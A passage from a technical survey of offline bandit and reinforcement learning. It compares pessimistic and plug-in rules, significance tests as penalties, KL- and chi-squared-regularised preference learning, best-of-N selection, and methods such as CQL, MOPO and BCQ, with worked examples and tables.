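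The comparison changes when only a few estimates are uncertain. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022, *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*) study a family of rules for models with d coefficients. Each rule builds a confidence set around the fitted coefficients and scores each policy by its lowest average reward within that set. One rule limits the total squared error across all coefficients. Another, called PUNC, limits the error in each direction separately. If every pair of context and action has its own coefficient, PUNC is the ordinary pessimistic rule with a separate penalty for each action.

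A set that limits total error has to be wide enough for moderate errors in all d directions at once, so the worst case within it can put all of that error in a single direction. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which only one direction matters, and the rule that uses this set has larger regret than PUNC by a factor of order sqrt(d), or about ten when d is 100. They prove that PUNC comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case regret for every class of problems they consider, and that no other rule in the family does.

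Their simulations, with d = 100, are consistent with this. When the true coefficients lined up with a single feature, which makes the problem easy for PUNC, the total-error rule did not benefit.

PUNC has two weaknesses. Its guarantee depends on how the analyst codes the features, since rotating them into an equivalent set can change its measure of difficulty by a factor of up to sqrt(d). The result also ignores logarithmic factors, which can be large enough to matter, as in the example with 100 contexts.

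A penalty for every context and action has another advantage. Jin and colleagues use such a penalty, and Li and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee holds for any future mix of contexts. A penalty on a policy's average requires the learner to know which contexts will be common.

#### A penalty that is easier to compute

Penalising whole policies can be hard in practice. A policy's estimated variance depends on all the records jointly, so the learner can't split the calculation into one term per record, as most machine-learning software requires. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* instead uses the penalty described earlier, a multiple of the average of 1/p, where p is an action's logging probability. That average is an upper limit on the variance of the policy's estimated loss, and it does split into one term per record.

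The paper also tested a variance-based penalty. In the conditions where it could be used, it reduced cost by a median of 19.1% compared with no penalty. The simpler penalty's median reduction of 11.7% covers a wider set of conditions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In a second set of experiments, where actions were numbers between 0 and 1, the median reductions were 25.2% for the variance-based penalty and 15.8% for the simpler one, with both penalties tested on the same conditions.

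The variance-based method was about ten times slower, and it didn't work with linear regression, which sometimes gave the best results. When each penalty was paired with its best learning method, the simpler penalty did better in 26% of settings. Using either penalty often made more difference than the choice between them. On one dataset, using a tenth of its million data points, the loss (times 100) was 45.5 with no penalty, 32.4 with the variance-based penalty and 31.6 with the simpler one.

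### Significance tests as penalties

Many organisations adopt a new treatment only if a trial shows a statistically significant benefit. If they know the value of the existing treatment and use a one-sided 5% test, they adopt the new one only when its estimated advantage exceeds 1.645 standard errors. This is the pessimistic rule with lambda = 1.645. A one-sided 1% test corresponds to lambda = 2.33, and the plug-in rule is a test at the 50% level.

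Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, worked out how a planner would have to weigh different mistakes to justify such a rule. Type I regret is the loss from adopting an inferior new treatment, and Type II regret is the loss from rejecting a superior one. The planner multiplies the largest possible Type I regret by a weight K, then chooses the threshold that minimizes the larger of this product and the largest possible Type II regret. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, explains that the best threshold makes these two quantities equal.

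For a normal estimate with standard error s and a true advantage or disadvantage of h standard errors, the two largest regrets are

- Type I: s times the maximum over h of h·Phi(−h − lambda)
- Type II: s times the maximum over h of h·Phi(lambda − h).

K is the second divided by the first. The table gives both regrets in units of s.

| Lambda | Test level | Largest Type I regret | Largest Type II regret | Implied weight K |
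|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.033 | 0.51 | 15 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.0082 | 0.84 | 102 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.0013 | 1.26 | 970 |

Using a 5% test to minimise worst-case regret means treating a loss from adopting a bad treatment as about 102 times as serious as an equal loss from missing a good one. Even a penalty of one standard error means treating it as 15 times as serious.

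The penalties in the theory of offline learning are often larger still. The Hoeffding penalty in the running example is about three standard errors for rewards of 0 or 1, which corresponds to a test at about the 0.15% level. The penalty of 3.2 for the adult social programmes would imply a weight of about 27,000 in a choice between one uncertain programme and one of known value. That comparison is slightly unfair because the penalty also has to guard against picking the luckiest of many options, but it shows that a penalty set to provide a reporting guarantee can be far from one that balances the two mistakes.

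*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives a medical example of this imbalance. Patients with a cancer live one year on average under the existing treatment. Under a new treatment, the average would be either four months or five years. A conventional test has a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The test's regret is 0.05 × 2/3, or 1/30 of a year, if the new treatment is worse, and 0.20 × 4, or 4/5 of a year, if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would change these to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the larger regret would fall by three-quarters.

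*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* criticizes the theory of testing for giving no reason for the conventional error rates and ignoring the size of the losses. The best defence of a strict test is that adoption may cause losses the trial doesn't measure, such as the expense of retraining staff or harms that appear years later. If so, it would be better to subtract an estimate of those losses directly, because the test's penalty shrinks as the trial gets larger and the losses don't.

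Disliking large regrets isn't enough to justify a penalty either. Opocher describes a result by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu for a planner who minimises the worst-case average of squared regret. If t is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error, the best rule gives the new treatment to a share of people equal to

exp(2.46·t)/(1 + exp(2.46·t)).

The share is 50% at t = 0, 92% at t = 1 and 8% at t = −1. This planner hedges when the evidence is weak, but treats the two kinds of mistake alike.

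Tests are usually more cautious than rules that minimise worst-case regret. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also finds this for tests at the conventional 1% and 5% levels. But *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compared the two approaches on real data and found 18 subgroups in which the minimax-regret rule withheld a treatment that a test would have provided, 2 at the 5% level and 16 more at the 10% level. Many of these subgroups had very unequal numbers of treated and untreated people.

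Opocher sets out a minimax-regret rule for randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes. The rule selects the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures, so unequal group sizes can affect the choice. If one treatment succeeds in 38 of 60 patients and the other in 21 of 30, the surpluses are 16 and 12, and the rule selects the first treatment even though its success rate is 63% and the other's is 70%. This rule minimises worst-case regret as judged before the trial, and a planner who has seen the results might reasonably depart from it.

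### Tuning the penalty on the same log

Machine learning practitioners usually set a parameter like alpha by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. This is difficult in offline learning because the policies produced by different penalties differ mainly in whether they take rarely logged actions, and the held-out data contain few records of those actions.

Suppose we split the log of 100 records of the common action and 4 of the rare one in half, so the held-out half has 50 and 2. Each value of alpha we try on the first half selects one of the two actions. If different values select different actions, we choose between them by comparing held-out averages, which is the plug-in rule with half the data. With a gap of 0.5, that comparison is wrong about 24% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.12. Tuning has therefore made things worse, because the plug-in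 rule on the whole log has an expected regret of 0.082.

We could instead compare the held-out lower bounds, but we would then have to choose the size of the penalty in those bounds. *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* tunes its penalty this way. It learns candidate policies on half the data and selects among them using a variance-based bound on the other half. The paper acknowledges that this selection is another offline learning problem. It is easier because there are only a few candidates, and the selection penalty can be smaller. We can't derive the right penalty directly from theory, because the multiplier that gives the paper's best guarantee depends on how well the log covers the best policy, which the learner doesn't know.

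Tuning worked well in those experiments because one penalty setting applied to thousands of contexts. Suppose a penalised policy and a plug-in policy disagree in 50 contexts, where the penalised policy chooses the common action and the plug-in policy chooses the rare one. Each context has 50 held-out records of the common action and 2 of the rare action. The held-out difference between the two actions has a standard error of 0.72 in one context and 0.10 when averaged over all 50. If the gap is always 0.5 and the rare action is better in 70% of these contexts, the plug-in policy is better by 0.2 on average and will usually score higher on the held-out data.

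A learner can estimate from a large log whether rare actions tend to be worth taking, much as a Bayesian learner can estimate a prior from other products, but neither can tell whether a particular rare action is an exception. Held-out data also can't correct a bias that affects the whole log. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to stronger patients, the training and held-out data will both overstate its value, and tuning may favour a small penalty because of that bias.

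A few new trials of the rare action would help more than any tuning of the penalty. With 50 more records of that action, the plug-in rule's expected regret in the two-action example would fall from 0.082 to below 0.001, and the penalties at alpha = −1 would differ by less than 0.04.

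## Objectives that keep the policy close to a reference policy

Developers of language models often train them on records of which answers people prefer. This is a contextual bandit problem with a huge number of actions, where the prompt is the context and the answer is the action. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and the one that a person preferred, but no reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model on text, then fit a reward model that predicts people's preferences, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get high estimated rewards.

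The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that an answer with reward r_1 beats one with reward r_0 with probability

exp(r_1)/(exp(r_1) + exp(r_0)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. The developers choose the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

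The last step usually maximises

average estimated reward − (1/eta)·KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is normally the language model as it was before this step. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability/reference probability) over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. If the new policy always gives one particular answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log(100), or about 4.6.

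A larger eta means a weaker penalty for deviating from the reference policy. For the policy in the last example, the penalty is 4.6 when eta is 1 and 0.046 when eta is 100. If the reference policy also produced the log, this penalty resembles a penalty for uncertainty, since both are larger for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, however, it does not shrink as the log grows.

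### Preference learning without the charge

Zhu and colleagues first consider a learner who maximises reward alone. In their example there is one prompt with four possible answers, and an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The first feature has a true weight of −1 and the second a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every answer.)

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
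|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The log contains n − 1 comparisons of answers 1 and 2 and a single comparison of answers 2 and 3. Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the learner can estimate that feature's weight accurately. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the single comparison, which answer 2 wins 27% of the time although it is worse. The fitted weight is then positive, and the plug-in rule chooses answer 1 or 2, with a regret of at least 1. In a large log, its expected regret is therefore about 0.27. (The theorem in the paper gives a lower bound of 0.1.)

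The pessimistic version scores each policy by its lowest average reward within a confidence set for the weights, like the rules that Li and colleagues study. The scores of answers 1 and 2 depend on the poorly known first weight, so their penalties stay large however large n is. Answer 4 never appears in the log, but its score depends only on the second weight, and the comparisons of answers 1 and 2 are informative about that weight. The log therefore covers answer 4 well, and its penalty shrinks as 1/sqrt(n), as does the bound on the pessimistic rule's regret.

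The design of the log changes with its size, as in the problem behind Proposition 1 of Rashidinejad and colleagues, because the log contains only one comparison between answers 2 and 3 however large it grows. With eleven such comparisons, answer 2 would win a majority only about 5% of the time, and the plug-in rule's expected regret would fall to about 0.05.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest a penalty for moving away from the reference policy as one substitute, because it keeps the policy within the region that the data cover. If this penalty keeps the policy there, a further penalty for uncertainty may be unnecessary.

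### How the charge affects each rule

The policy that maximises the charged objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(eta·reward).

The plug-in rule puts the estimated rewards into this formula, and the pessimistic rule puts in the estimated rewards minus their penalties. Both policies randomize over actions.

In the running example, the log has 1,000 records of A averaging 0.60 and 10 of B averaging 0.70. Suppose that A's true mean is 0.60 and that the reference policy takes A and B in the same proportions as the log. In the table, a policy's charged regret is the best possible value of the charged objective minus the value that policy achieves.

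| Eta | Probability of B, plug-in | Probability of B, pessimistic | Plug-in charged regret if mu_B = 0.50 | Pessimistic charged regret if mu_B = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.04% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 99.5% | almost 0 | 0.145 | 0.054 |

When eta is 1, both rules almost reproduce the reference policy, and neither can lose much. When eta is 100, they make nearly the same choices as they would without the charge, and the choice between them matters again. (The plug-in regret of 0.145 exceeds the gap of 0.10 because the policy also pays about 0.046 for leaving the reference policy.)

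A strong penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps because it makes the problem smooth, like the shop's choice of how much stock to order, so the loss is proportional to the square of the estimation error. Estimation errors shrink as 1/sqrt(n) with n records, so regret on the penalized objective can shrink as 1/n. Reaching a regret of epsilon on that objective then takes on the order of 1/epsilon records instead of 1/epsilon².

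### Why the plug-in rule can be enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the plug-in rule achieves this faster rate without a penalty for uncertainty. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the Bradley-Terry model, the argument has three main steps:

1. Charged regret is at most eta times the average squared error of the estimated rewards, after removing any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The average is over answers from an intermediate policy, which is the best charged policy for some reward function between the estimated one and the true one.
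2. Since exp(eta·reward) lies between 1 and exp(eta), every such policy gives each answer at most exp(eta) times its reference probability, and at least exp(−eta) times.
3. The average squared error under the intermediate policy is therefore at most exp(eta) times the average under the reference policy, which shrinks as 1/n if the log covers the reference policy.

Without the penalty, there is no limit like the one in step 2, so the plug-in rule can put all its probability on an answer that rarely appears in the log.

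Let M be the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct. The theorem guarantees a charged regret of at most epsilon, with probability at least 1 − delta, if the number of comparisons is at least

6·eta·exp(2·eta + 1)·C·log(M/delta)/epsilon.

C measures how well the log covers pairs of answers from the reference policy, and equals 1 if that policy produced both answers in every comparison. The factor 6·eta·exp(2·eta + 1) is about 120 when eta is 1 and about 1.8 million when eta is 5. With 1,000 candidate models, C = 1, delta = 0.05 and epsilon = 0.01, the theorem requires about 120,000 comparisons when eta is 1 and about 1.8 billion when eta is 5.

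These figures are rough. The proof multiplies by exp(eta) twice where once would be enough, and removing the extra multiplication would lower the factor at eta = 5 to about 12,000. But the proof also omits a square when it converts errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards, and correcting this would raise the factor about fourfold.

Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate is again 1/epsilon, but the corresponding factor is about 95,000 even when eta is 1.

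### What the plug-in guarantee requires

Wu and colleagues call their coverage condition single-policy coverage because it concerns only the reference policy. But step 2 implies that a log covering the reference policy also covers every candidate policy, up to a factor of exp(eta). The result therefore doesn't show that the plug-in rule can work with a log that covers only one good policy. It also doesn't apply to the four-answer example of Zhu and colleagues. Answer 4 is missing from that log, so C is infinite if the reference policy ever gives that answer.

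The factor exp(eta) sometimes overstates how much a policy can raise an answer's probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, a policy can raise an answer's reference probability p by a factor of at most 1/p. With ten answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio is at most 10, however weak the penalty. This limit is little help with long texts, where each possible answer has a tiny reference probability and 1/p is very large.

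In the earlier example with ten inferior actions, each logged once, the plug-in rule fails again as the charge weakens. Suppose the best action, which always pays 1/2, has 100 records, three of the inferior actions paid 1 and the others paid 0, and the reference policy takes the actions in the same proportions as the log. When eta is 1, the best charged policy takes inferior actions 7% of the time and the plug-in policy takes them 8% of the time. When eta rises to 10, weakening the charge, the best charged policy takes them 0.8% of the time and the plug-in policy 82%. The example doesn't establish that the amount of data must grow exponentially with eta, a question Wu and colleagues leave open.

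A more basic limitation is that the guarantee covers only charged regret. In the running example with mu_B = 0.70 and eta = 1, the policy that maximizes the charged objective takes B only 1.1% of the time and earns 0.601 on average. It has zero charged regret, even though a policy that always took B would earn 0.70. Charged regret is a sensible measure if closeness to the reference policy is valuable in itself, for example because the reward model measures only part of what makes an answer good.

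If the goal is reward alone, the penalty for departing from the reference policy must be weak, which means eta must be large. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective has an expected reward of at least the best action's reward minus log(1/p)/eta, where p is that action's probability under the reference policy. When p is 1%, eta must be about 92 for this bound to ensure a loss of at most 0.05 relative to the best action. The factor in the theorem is then about 10^83, so the theorem's guarantee is useless.

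Wu and colleagues' experiments do little to fill this gap, because they study online learning and do not compare the plug-in rule with a pessimistic rule on a fixed log. They compare it with optimistic methods, using six actions and mostly eta = 1. The plug-in rule had slightly higher cumulative regret than these methods but improved at a similar rate.

### Pessimism with the same charge

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, study the pessimistic rule under KL regularisation. They start from the same bound as step 1 above but don't need the factor exp(eta). If the penalised estimates never exceed the true rewards, computing the policy from rewards closer to the estimates makes the answers with the largest errors less likely relative to the others. The average squared error is therefore largest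 under the policy computed from the true rewards, which is the best policy under KL regularisation, and the logged data need to cover only that policy.

The amount of data they require is proportional to eta/epsilon and to a measure of how uncertain the rewards are under the best charged policy. This bound has no explicit exponential factor, but coverage can introduce one. If the reference policy produced the log, the coverage coefficient C\* is the largest ratio of the best charged policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, and it can be close to exp(eta). Pessimism helps most when C\* is much smaller than exp(eta). Zhao and colleagues also prove that when epsilon is small, for any limit on C\* between 2 and exp(eta/4), every rule needs at least order eta·C\*/epsilon records on some problem.

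Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give a more complete answer for logged rewards with S contexts and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the pessimistic rule's charged regret is at most of order

- eta·S·A·C\*/n when the charge is strong
- sqrt(S·A·C\*/n) when the charge is weak.

They prove matching lower bounds, so no rule can do much better in the worst case. The rate changes when eta is about sqrt(n/(S·A·C\*)), which is about 10 with one context, ten actions, C\* = 10 and 10,000 records. Above this value, the penalty no longer gives a faster rate.

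The factor A, which is absent from the earlier bound without a penalty, arises because the best policy under the penalty spreads its probability over all the equally good actions, so C\* can be small even if each of them is rare. Suppose 30 of 90 equally common actions tie for best. With a very weak penalty, C\* is about 3, while a policy that always takes one of those 30 actions has a coefficient of 90.

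*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises the existing results for the KL penalty in the same way. Plug-in methods reach the 1/epsilon rate if the log covers all policies, or with an extra factor exponential in eta if it covers the reference policy. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, and their bounds grow as a power of eta. For tasks with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) similarly gives a plug-in bound that is exponential in both eta and the number of steps, and uses pessimism to remove the exponential factor. According to the paper, additional structure can remove it without pessimism.

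These comparisons are only between upper bounds. The lower bounds apply to every rule, so they don't show that the plug-in rule needs exponentially more data than the pessimistic one.

### A charge that removes the need for coverage

Zhao and colleagues also consider charges that rise more steeply than the KL divergence. One is based on the chi-squared divergence, which here is half the average of

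(new probability/reference probability − 1)²

over answers from the reference policy. If a policy always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1%, this divergence is 49.5, compared with 4.6 for KL.

Under this penalty, the number of records the plug-in rule needs is of order eta/epsilon times the logarithm of the number of candidate models, with no coverage coefficient. An answer's probability rises linearly with its estimated reward, rather than exponentially as under KL. For rewards between 0 and 1, no answer gets more than 1 + eta times its reference probability. When eta is 5, this limit is 6, compared with 148 under KL. The learned policy therefore stays close to the answers that the log covers.

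The same limit prevents the policy from giving a rare but excellent answer often. When eta is 5, an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can reach a probability of at most 6%, even if its estimated reward is correct and far above those of other answers.

In simulations and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage affected regret on the penalized objective when the penalty was KL, but hardly affected it when the penalty was chi-squared and there was enough logged data. They used the pessimistic rule with KL and the plug-in rule with chi-squared, so the experiments don't compare the two rules under the same penalty.

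### Choosing the best of N answers

A developer can also use a reward model without adjusting the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model produces N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest estimated reward. This applies the plug-in rule to a random set of candidates. It gives any answer at most N times its reference probability, so N limits departures from the reference policy much as exp(eta) does under the KL penalty.

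Increasing N makes it more likely that the set contains an excellent answer, but also that it contains a bad answer with an inflated estimate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that regret can be at least

(1 − exp(−3))·sqrt(N·e²/32),

or about 0.17·e·sqrt(N), where e is the root-mean-square error of the reward model over answers from the reference policy. If e is 0.05, this is 0.08 for N = 100 and 0.17 for N = 400.

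A reward model with a small average error can still lead to poor selections. Suppose 97% of answers have a reward of 0.50, which the model estimates correctly. The other 3% have a true reward of 0.25 but an estimate of 0.54. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.05, because the bad answers are rare. A single sampled answer has an expected regret of 0.0075. With ten samples, the system returns a bad answer 26% of the time and expected regret rises to 0.066. With 100 samples, it returns a bad answer 95% of the time and expected regret is 0.24.

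The paper's pessimistic alternative uses rejection sampling, which accepts each sampled answer with a probability that depends on its estimated reward. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows. A chi-squared penalty illustrates the kind of protection this can provide. With the estimates above and eta set to 5, the best policy under that penalty gives bad answers 3.6% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.009. But if the estimate of 0.54 were correct, the same policy would gain almost nothing from it, while best-of-100 would find one of those answers 95% of the time.

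### When only the top-ranked answer matters

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies how quickly a reward model fitted without pessimism learns which answer is best. Kang measures the regret from always giving the answer with the highest estimated reward among those the reference policy could give. This is ordinary regret, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

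The two measures can disagree. In the running example with mu_B = 0.50 and eta = 1, the plug-in rule's charged regret is only 0.0002, but B has the highest estimated reward, and always choosing B has a regret of 0.10. Conversely, if the estimates exaggerate the lead of the better action, always choosing the top-ranked action has no regret, while the plug-in rule still has a small charged regret. A guarantee for charged regret therefore doesn't cover using the reward model to pick a single answer.

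Kang proves that if the reference policy produced the logged answers, the expected regret of the top-ranked answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Reaching a regret of epsilon then takes on the order of log(1/epsilon) comparisons, compared with 1/epsilon for charged regret. The regret falls this quickly because, as in the earlier results for problems with fixed gaps, errors matter only if they change the order of the answers.

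The main assumption is that, under the true reward function and every candidate, the best answer to almost every prompt has a reward at least a fixed amount higher than any other answer's. Kang defends this by arguing that users may not reliably notice very small differences. But a language model can usually express the same content in many nearly equivalent ways, so most open-ended prompts seem unlikely to have a single answer with a clearly higher reward than the rest.

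Kang's result is compatible with the negative result for best-of-N selection. The best-of-N bound assumes a reward model with a given average error, which allows large errors on rare answers. Kang considers a growing log, in which comparisons eventually correct even those errors. How long this takes depends on how rare the answers are. Suppose answer B is better than A by 0.1 but has a reference probability of only 1%. If the reference policy generates both of the answers being compared each time, only about 2% of the comparisons are between A and B, and B wins 52.5% of those. A would still rank first in the log about 16% of the time after 20,000 comparisons, and about 0.1% of the time after 200,000.

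## Long tasks with learned value functions and models

When a task requires a series of decisions, as when a robot walks or a doctor adjusts a treatment over several months, the value of an action depends partly on later choices. The learner has to estimate the rewards from those choices, and errors in these estimates carry over into its estimates for earlier actions.

One way to avoid this is to judge a policy only by the logged sequences that match its choices from start to finish. Jiang and Xie explain why this needs far too much data on long tasks. If the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, only about one sequence in a million follows a given plan throughout.

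Most methods therefore learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They split the log into single steps, each with a state, an action, a reward r and a next state s'. A typical method then repeats two operations:

1. For every logged step, compute the target r + gamma × (the highest Q(s', a') over all actions a').
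2. Fit Q to these targets.

The first operation applies the plug-in rule at the next state, s', and treats the highest estimate as the true value. The reward r comes from the log, but the log may contain no record of the action with that estimate in s'.

### A two-step example

Suppose a learner chooses between stopping, which gives a reward of 0.60, and continuing, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a choice among three actions. The learner knows all of this exactly, but has only estimates of the three actions' mean rewards. Each true mean is 0.50, so stopping is better by 0.10. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 0.20.

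The highest of the three estimates averages 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.67. The plug-in learner continues whenever at least one estimate exceeds 0.60, which happens 67% of the time, so its expected regret is 0.067. As in Smith and Winkler's example, choosing among the three equal actions causes no regret, so the inflated estimate causes regret only by affecting the first choice.

More records of the first choice would not help, nor would a penalty based only on those records. The penalty has to apply at the second step. If the learner subtracts one standard error from each of the three estimates, the choice among them stays the same, but the learner continues only when the highest estimate exceeds 0.80. The table also includes the opposite case, in which the later actions are worth 0.70 and continuing is better by 0.10.

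| True mean of the later actions | Better first choice | Plug-in regret | Regret with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Stop | 0.067 | 0.019 |
| 0.70 | Continue | 0.003 | 0.033 |

The penalty lowers regret by 0.048 in the first case and raises it by 0.030 in the second, so it lowers average regret if the probability that stopping is better is above about 0.38. In the earlier example with one common and one rare action, the corresponding probability had to be above one half for a penalty of one standard error to help. The penalty does better here because the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.17 on average, and subtracting 0.20 roughly cancels this.

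The overestimate grows with the length of the task. Over ten such choices in a row, each step adds 0.17, for a total of about 1.7. For a plan fixed in advance, the errors would average zero and partly cancel, so their total would have a standard deviation of about 0.63.

### Errors that grow during training

Jiang and Xie note that, for a fixed policy, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor gamma, so repeated updating is not harmful in itself. But fitting a neural network to the value of one action also changes its estimates for other actions, including ones that never appear in the log.

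Suppose a task has a single state that always leads back to itself, and the log contains only one action, whose reward is zero. Every action's true value is also zero. Suppose too that whenever the network estimates the logged action's value at x > 0, it estimates an unlogged action's value at 1.05x. With gamma = 0.99, the next target for the logged action is 0.99 × 1.05x, or about 1.04x. After 500 rounds of training, the estimate is about 260 million times its starting value, and the log contains no data that would correct it.

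*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for mistaken value estimates of unseen actions. An online learner would correct such an estimate after trying the action, but an offline learner can't try it.

Their experiments tested DDPG, a standard online method, on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned at the same time from identical data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The agent that did not choose the actions did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Since the algorithm and the data were the same, this is good evidence that it matters whether an agent can test its estimates by acting on them. DDPG also fell well short of the behaviour policy when it learned from an expert's data and from a million steps collected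 with a lot of random exploration.

### Lower values for unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the learned policy favours and raises those of logged actions. If each state and action has its own estimate, minimising the objective gives

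Q(s, a) = target − alpha·(pi(a)/beta(a) − 1),

where pi(a) is the learned policy's probability of taking the action in that state, beta(a) is the action's share of the log there, and alpha is a positive number. The penalty is large when the policy takes an action much more often than the behaviour policy did. An action that the policy takes less often than the behaviour policy gets a small bonus.

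CQL's penalty, averaged over the policy's actions, is alpha times the policy's chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy, so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty in the previous section. In the running example, B makes up about 1% of the log and averages 0.10 more than A. The policy that maximises the penalised value takes B about 6% of the time when alpha is 0.01 and about 50% when alpha is 0.001.

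Like that charge, the CQL penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows. With 100 times as many records, these percentages would be the same, but the ordinary pessimistic rule would choose B. Kumar and colleagues prove that a smaller alpha is enough for a valid lower bound as the data grow, but this doesn't help a learner who keeps alpha fixed.

The version they mainly use doesn't need the policy's probabilities. For each logged state, it penalises

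log(sum over actions of exp(Q(s, a))) − average Q(s, a) over the logged actions.

The first term is close to the highest estimated action value in the state, so training lowers the estimates for whichever actions currently have the highest ones, unless those actions also appear in the log.

### Lower rewards where a model is uncertain

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use the log to learn a model that predicts the next state and reward. The learner then practises in the model, where it can reach states that the log doesn't contain. To discourage it from exploiting the model's mistakes, the algorithm replaces the reward at each simulated step with

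r(s, a) − lambda·u(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action.

An exact identity justifies the penalty. The difference between a policy's simulated and true value equals gamma times the discounted sum, along the simulated path, of the model's errors in predicting the next state's value. If lambda·u is at least as large as gamma times each of these errors, the penalised value can't exceed the true value. A policy can still leave the logged data if the extra reward outweighs the penalties.

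The penalty that guarantees this can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and gamma = 0.99, a state's value can be as high as 100. A model that puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next states can therefore misjudge the expected value of the next state by up to 1. The safe penalty for that step is 0.99, almost as large as the maximum reward. In practice, MOPO estimates u from the variance that the learned model predicts, which may not bound the true error, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

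Much of the benefit may come from the model rather than the penalty. Yu and colleagues found that MBPO, the same kind of method without a penalty, did much better offline than soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method that learns values without a model. They report that adding the penalty improved results further.

### Limits on leaving the logged actions

A third approach restricts the actions available to the learner. Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the log. For each state, it draws n candidate actions from this model, adjusts each one within a small range and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ copies the behaviour policy when n = 1 and no adjustment is allowed, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and the range grow.

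This is much like best-of-N selection with the behaviour policy as the reference. An action that makes up 1% of the log in some state appears among ten candidates only about 10% of the time.

BCQ also uses two value networks and computes its targets from lambda × (the lower estimate) + (1 − lambda) × (the higher one). If the estimates are 5 and 9 and lambda is 0.75, the result is 6, whereas their plain average is 7. The two estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so this weighting acts as a mild penalty for uncertainty.

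In a simplified version with a finite table of states, the learner may take only actions that appear in the log for that state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are deterministic, this version finds the best policy that stays within the log and does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state. One record of each action in a state is enough, because a second would show the same result. If outcomes are random, the restriction does not protect against an action that was logged once and happened to do well, as in the earlier example with ten inferior actions.

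*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) classifies such limits as a form of pessimism because they in effect assign the worst possible value to actions outside the log.

### How badly unpenalised methods failed

Kumar and colleagues published the clearest early numbers, comparing CQL with SAC and with behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions. The table averages the methods' scores over three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

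| Source of the data | SAC | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 15.3 | 4.5 | 17.7 |
| Medium policy | −0.9 | 23.9 | 60.5 |
| Mixture of policies | 1.0 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| Medium and expert policies | 1.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 |
| Random and expert policies | 19.8 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| Expert policy | −0.5 | 113.9 | 122.9 |

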